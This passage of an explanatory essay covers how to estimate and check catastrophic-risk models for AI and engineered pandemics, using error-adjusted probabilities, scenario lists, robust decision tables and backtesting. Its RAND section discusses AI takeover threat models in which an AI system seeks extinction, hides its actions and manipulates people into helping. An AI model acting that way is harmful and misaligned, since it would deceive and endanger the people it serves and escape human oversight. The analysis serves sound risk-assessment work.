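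P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose the report looks so solid that a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. The reader thinks that, if there is a flaw, the disaster has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, which is a thousand times the figure in the report, so nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

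Ord and colleagues give several reasons to think that one in a thousand is a low estimate of the error rate. One analysis of medical journals estimated that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though they know a mistake could kill someone. The physicists who designed the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Their theory was sound and their arithmetic may have been too, which is why Ord and colleagues want readers to check the theory, the model and the calculations separately.

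One of their examples is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared it might create a form of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions in space for billions of years without destroying the stars, and calculated a risk below two in a billion per year. The physicists' argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

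Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out a gap in arguments of this kind in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, when the accelerator had already been running for five years. The Earth's survival can't show that planets are rarely destroyed, because nobody on a destroyed planet would be alive to observe it. They used the ages of planets to calculate a new bound on how often such disasters happen, reasoning that if they were common, observers would be unlikely to be on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* soon disputed this, arguing that on Tegmark and Bostrom's own assumptions, nothing about how often planets are destroyed can be inferred from the date of the Earth's formation. The problem of missing observers matters for human extinction but hardly at all for an epidemic that kills 10,000 people, since plenty of people would survive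 to record it.

One objection to Ord and colleagues is that a flawed argument might just as easily overstate the risk as understate it. They reply that an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. Another objection is that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out.

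A more serious weakness is that the corrected figure depends almost entirely on P(X | ¬A), for which there is usually no evidence. If the reader in the example had set it at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would have been two in a billion, and the correction would barely have mattered. The formula shows that the published estimate is overconfident, but it can't be used to calculate a better one without that evidence.

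The argument applies most strongly to claims that an AI model is safe. Suppose a developer calculates that a new model adds a one in a million chance of catastrophe each year, but there is a 1 per cent chance that its tests missed something important and the added risk is really one in a thousand. The overall added risk is then about 11 in a million. Righetti's estimates are high enough for errors to matter in both directions. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that his figure of 0.15 per cent is badly wrong. If the true figure in that case would be 1 per cent, the overall risk rises to 0.32 per cent, and if it would be 0.01 per cent, the overall risk falls to 0.12 per cent.

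### The lone virus terrorist

An analysis can also be correct about every scenario it covers and still miss the one that happens. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that work on AI safety is "overly focused" on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". They think it pays too little attention to states, organised terrorist groups, chemical weapons, explosives and diseases that don't pass from person to person. They want separate tests for chemical weapons and viruses, because making them involves different technical steps and a test of one reveals little about the other. They also warn that someone who asks an AI model about explosives may be practising for something worse, and that a system built to detect only pandemic threats would miss this warning sign.

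The complaint is partly fair. Righetti's model covers only lone attackers and very small groups, the participants in the Active Site trial were novices, and the lower thresholds of the large AI companies describe people with limited skill or resources. There are good reasons for this focus, since novices have more to learn from a chatbot than experts do, and researchers can recruit novices for a trial but can't recruit a hostile government. But the second reason is a matter of convenience and has no bearing on where the danger lies. When Gupta and colleagues tested four kinds of weapon, the only material uplift they confirmed was for radiological weapons, which get far less attention than viruses.

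Hersman and Nelson overstate the case a little, since the Munich exercise was about a well-resourced group, and the higher thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI cover experts. They also call the neglected threats "more probable" without giving figures. They may be unable to give any because, as they point out, governments hold the classified intelligence about attackers and companies hold the records of how people use AI. They propose partnerships in which staff with security clearances would see both.

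Montague, in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, goes further and concludes that only a well-resourced group acting deliberately could create a new biological agent with global effects. On this view, governments should put less effort into controlling what large numbers of scientists can buy, and more into intelligence work that could detect a big weapons programme. This conflicts less with Righetti's model than it seems to, because Righetti's main estimates concern known viruses and Montague's conclusion concerns new agents. But Montague relies on a theoretical model because data are lacking. If the argument is sound, poorly resourced attackers have zero probability of creating such an agent, so the formula from Ord and colleagues applies to this conclusion.

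Adding states, chemical weapons and explosives would improve the list, but nobody could show that it was complete. Jackson and colleagues found no objective test for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. They reported that coverage is only partial even for cyberattacks, where analysts have catalogues of real cases.

A technique that biologists use to count animals can help estimate, within limits, how many scenarios have been missed. Suppose two teams separately list the ways a pandemic might start. The first lists 40, the second lists 30, and 20 are on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's routes, so it may have found about two-thirds of all routes, which suggests a total of 60. Together the teams listed 50, so about ten may be missing from both lists.

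The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every route was equally easy to think of. Real teams have read the same reports and watched the same films, so their lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate of missing routes will be too low. Two identical lists might mean that nothing is missing or that both teams have the same blind spot, so the method can show that a list is incomplete but not that it is complete.

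### A scenario as a counterexample

A single scenario can disprove the claim that an event is impossible, although no list of scenarios can prove it. A RAND team used scenarios in this way in a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team was sceptical of forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0 and 10 per cent. It instead tried to refute the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

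The team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They considered only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They also counted only the death of every human being, since a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. They then examined three threats.

| Threat | Finding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not an extinction threat | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not reach everyone or ruin all farmland |
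| Engineered pandemics | A plausible extinction threat | Near-total lethality seems possible, but isolated communities would be hard to reach |
| Changes to the climate | Possible, though not through carbon dioxide | Some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for centuries |

The standard in the second row is demanding, since a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive.

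The team concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about but not impossible. An AI system would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, be able to persuade people to help and hide its actions, and be able to keep operating after human society had collapsed. According to Vermeer, the attempt would fail if any one of these were missing.

Vermeer describes three people analysing each threat in turn, which is less like an experiment than the "three simulations" described in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). That is enough for the purpose, because a counterexample only has to be possible, whatever its probability. The findings against extinction are weaker, because a team that fails to find a route through nuclear war has not shown that there is none, and its confidence depends on models of fallout and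 climate that might contain errors.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, disputes that isolated survivors would be a major obstacle. It argues that once people had permanently lost control to an AI system, the system could spend centuries tracking down survivors, or make some people kill the others. This is a good objection to a scenario that ends soon after the disaster, but it assumes a permanent loss of control, which includes most of what Vermeer's four conditions were meant to examine. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely an AI system is to gain such control and keep it, and neither has evidence that could settle the matter.

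The four conditions may be more useful than the verdict, because researchers can look for them one at a time. They can test whether AI systems deceive people, and governments can watch who controls chemical plants and weapons. Vermeer also recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. All three would be worth considering even if no AI system ever became dangerous.

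### Policies for many futures

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making in the early 2000s for problems such as climate change and water supply, where experts can't agree on the probabilities. The analyst tests each policy in many possible futures and looks for one that does acceptably in most of them. A conventional analyst would first estimate how likely each future is and then pick the policy with the best average result. In robust decision making, the analyst uses probabilities only at the end, if they are still needed.

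An invented example shows the difference. A government can afford only one of three defences, which cost the same. Each figure is the share of the harm that a defence would prevent.

| Defence | Group orders DNA to make a known virus | Known virus escapes from a laboratory | New virus emerges naturally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on DNA orders | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Vaccine stockpile for the known virus | 60% | 60% | 0% |
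| Early detection and rapid response | 40% | 40% | 50% |

An official who has just finished an exercise about the first scenario would choose the checks. Early detection ranks last in that scenario, but it is the only defence that prevents at least a third of the harm in every scenario.

Analysts also compare policies by **regret**, the gap between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best available policy for that future would have achieved. The largest regret is 60 points for the checks (if the virus escapes from a laboratory), 50 for the stockpile (if a new virus emerges) and 40 for early detection (if a group orders DNA). A government that wants to keep its largest regret as small as possible would choose early detection.

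It can then work out how confident someone would have to be to choose differently. The stockpile prevents more harm on average than early detection only if the two scenarios with the known virus account for more than about 71 per cent of the expected harm. The checks do so only if groups ordering DNA account for more than half of it. Officials may be unable to say whether that share is 10 or 30 per cent, but both figures lead to the same choice.

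A policy that does acceptably in every column of the table is robust only against the futures the analyst included. If the analyst added an anthrax attack, which can kill before a slow detection system raises the alarm, early detection might no longer do acceptably in every case. A fixed table also leaves out attackers who change their plans once they see the defence. The result depends on cost too, since a sensible government might also buy the checks if they cost a tenth as much as the other defences.

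**Scenario discovery** is a way to find the futures in which a policy fails. The analyst runs a model many times with different inputs, marks the failures and looks for a simple description that covers most of them, rather than starting with a story. The Munich model, which assumes 2.4 new infections per case and a 40 per cent cut from masks and distancing, can serve as a small example. The table varies both assumptions and gives the number of new infections per case once controls begin. The outbreak grows wherever that number is above 1.

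| New infections per case before controls | 20% cut | 40% cut | 60% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2.0 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 2.4 | 1.92 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| 3.0 | 2.40 | 1.80 | 1.20 |

Masks and distancing fail to stop the outbreak in eight of the 12 futures. A simple description of the danger is "at least 2 new infections per case, and a cut of 40 per cent or less". It fits six futures, and the outbreak grows in all six. The description captures six of the eight failures, a share that analysts call its coverage, so its coverage is 75 per cent. Its density, the share of the futures it fits that are failures, is 100 per cent. A real study would vary many more inputs over thousands of runs and use a computer to search for such descriptions.

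The Munich story is one cell of this table, while the description covers a whole region. It shows officials that they should watch how easily the disease spreads and how far people are willing to change their behaviour. It also shows where a plan needs a second measure, such as a faster vaccine. Scenario discovery can find unexpected combinations of known factors, but it will miss a factor that nobody put in the model.

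### Precaution and the demand for evidence

Robust choices are easiest when the measures would be useful even if the danger turned out not to be real. The choice is harder when a measure has serious downsides and helps only if a disputed danger is real, as with broad limits on AI models that are also used to speed up medical research. Some people would act before there is proof, because a pandemic could kill millions. Others want better evidence before they restrict something useful.

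*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the first position, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be to justify action. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 despite warnings from engineers, including Roger Boisjoly. The paper argues that those engineers, like people worried about AI, had no large statistical trials to give them objective probabilities, and that decision-makers often have to rely on rough expert judgement. A government can't avoid the problem by waiting, because waiting is also a decision.

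This principle could let anyone block anything by imagining a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the problem doesn't arise for AI, because the probabilities that people claim are far from tiny. But those probabilities are guesses. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, and that people who quote a figure often mean different things by "doom". The reply therefore works only for someone who already gives these guesses some weight, and the other side disputes that they deserve any.

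In 2024, Peppin and colleagues judged the research on AI and biological risk to be young and often speculative. They wanted policy to be based on precise threat models and sound experiments, and objected to compulsory tests that might not measure the danger. Some of the experiments they asked for have since been done. Vermeer takes the risk of extinction seriously but rejects a shutdown of AI because he thinks people value its benefits too much to give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. Since his objection is about what people would lose, better evidence about the risk might not change it.

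Whether the dispute affects the decision depends on how much harm a restriction would do. Suppose a restriction on AI would halve the risk of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, but would also delay new medicines and so cause 5,000 deaths a year. If the annual risk is 1 per cent, the restriction saves 12,500 lives a year on average and is worth having. If the risk is 0.15 per cent, it saves about 1,900 and does more harm than good. The restriction would be worthwhile on either estimate if the delay caused 500 deaths a year, and on neither if it caused 20,000. Better evidence about the probability is most valuable for measures that would cause a number of deaths between the two estimates of lives saved.

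False alarms can also do harm. In 1976, American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people against a new strain. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in about one in 100,000 people who received it. Officials could still defend the decision to make the vaccine, since they could have stored it while they waited to see whether the virus spread, but giving it to millions of healthy people was much harder to reverse.

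Monitoring systems can produce far more false alarms than correct warnings because attackers are so rare. Suppose 100 of an AI company's 100 million users are planning an attack. A system that flags 90 per cent of the attackers and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would produce 90 correct warnings and about 100,000 false alarms. The company could reasonably look more closely at flagged users, but it would be badly wrong to report them all to the police.

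Precaution is therefore easiest to defend when the measure is cheap or reversible, and when preparing it takes longer than gathering the evidence. A company can build filters before it knows whether it needs them, and relax them if a good trial finds little uplift. Permanent limits on research need a stronger case. A decade without a catastrophe would not settle the dispute, because it would be likely whether the precaution had worked or had never been needed.

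### What can be checked

The usual way to validate a risk model is **backtesting**, or comparing its predictions with past events. Insurers, for example, can check a flood model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues explain that backtesting isn't possible for catastrophic AI risks because the only data that could fully validate such a model would come from the disasters it is meant to help prevent.

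Even for cyberattacks, sources disagree so much about the damage that backtesting is difficult. As attackers come to use AI routinely, analysts will also find it harder to learn how often an attack succeeds without it, and may have to recruit volunteers to measure that baseline.

Analysts can still check parts of a model by comparing its predictions for smaller and more common events with the record, as Ord and colleagues suggest. The event tree for the Munich story gave one pandemic for every 100 serious attempts. An analyst who uses it to support an annual risk of 0.1 per cent is therefore also assuming one serious attempt every ten years, or about five in 50 years. If police records for those 50 years contained 20, the analyst would know that the assumed number of attempts was wrong without a pandemic having occurred. The tree also implies that 45 in 100 attempts fail for technical reasons,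 which investigators could compare with known cases. Secret and undetected attempts would limit the test, but it is far more informative than waiting for a pandemic.

Controlled trials can test other parts of a model, as the Active Site trial did for laboratory work. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the results of such studies with the model's estimate before using them to adjust it, because a trial can't test a model that has already been adjusted to fit it.

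They also describe checks that need no outside data. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one input at a time to see how much the answer changes. If a plausible change in one guess multiplies the estimated risk by ten, readers should know. The analyst can also check whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the figures. Both checks test only whether the model is stable, so a model can pass them and still be wrong about the world.

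Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that tracking assumptions was more achievable than full validation. A model's maintainers would record each assumption with the evidence for it and their confidence in it, and revisit the assumption when something relevant changes. Part of the record for a model like Righetti's might look like this.

| Assumption | Main evidence | What should reopen it |
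|---|---|---|
| LLMs add little to novices' success in the laboratory | A trial of mid-2025 models | A trial of newer models, or a large jump in ability |
| About one STEM graduate in 33 million would try in a given year | A few past cases and analogies | New arrests or intelligence |
| Suppliers stop most dangerous DNA orders | Suppliers' own tests | An unannounced test order that gets through |

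The participants did not agree on how often to update a model, but most preferred to update it in response to events rather than on a fixed schedule. A fixed schedule could waste effort in a year when little had changed.

Independent models offer a further check. If two teams make different assumptions and reach similar answers, each answer becomes more credible, and if they disagree, the gap shows which assumptions matter. Physicists used three arguments in this way to assess whether the Large Hadron Collider, an accelerator near Geneva, could create a dangerous black hole. All three would have to fail before there was any danger. They first argued that any black hole would decay at once. If it didn't, it should also be unable to lose its electric charge, and charged black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Earth. If that argument was wrong too, the survival of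 very dense stars showed that black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

The benefit of combining arguments depends on their having different weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, both are flawed only one time in a million. If half of each argument's chance of a flaw comes from an assumption they share, both are flawed about one time in 2,000. Many estimates of biological risk share inputs and experts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

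Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted best, a technique called Bayesian model averaging. They can adjust the weights every day. If two models started with equal weight, and one put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.15 per cent and the other at 1.0 per cent, fifty years without an epidemic would shift the weights only to about 61–39 in favour of the first. For engineered pandemics, the weights would stay close to whatever the analysts chose at the start.

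Jackson and colleagues point out that risk models can give different estimates of the size of a risk and still rank the defences in the same order. That ranking is enough for a government that only has to choose between defences. A regulator deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release should ask for cautious assumptions and an upper bound on the risk.

Who checks a risk model also matters. Some workshop participants argued that AI developers should produce at least a basic risk model and that outsiders should be free to challenge it with their own information. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit that developer. Some participants suggested a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the results of many independent models. They also noted that governments with an interest in low estimates can pressure a panel that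 works by consensus. AI companies and the countries that host them would have the same interest.
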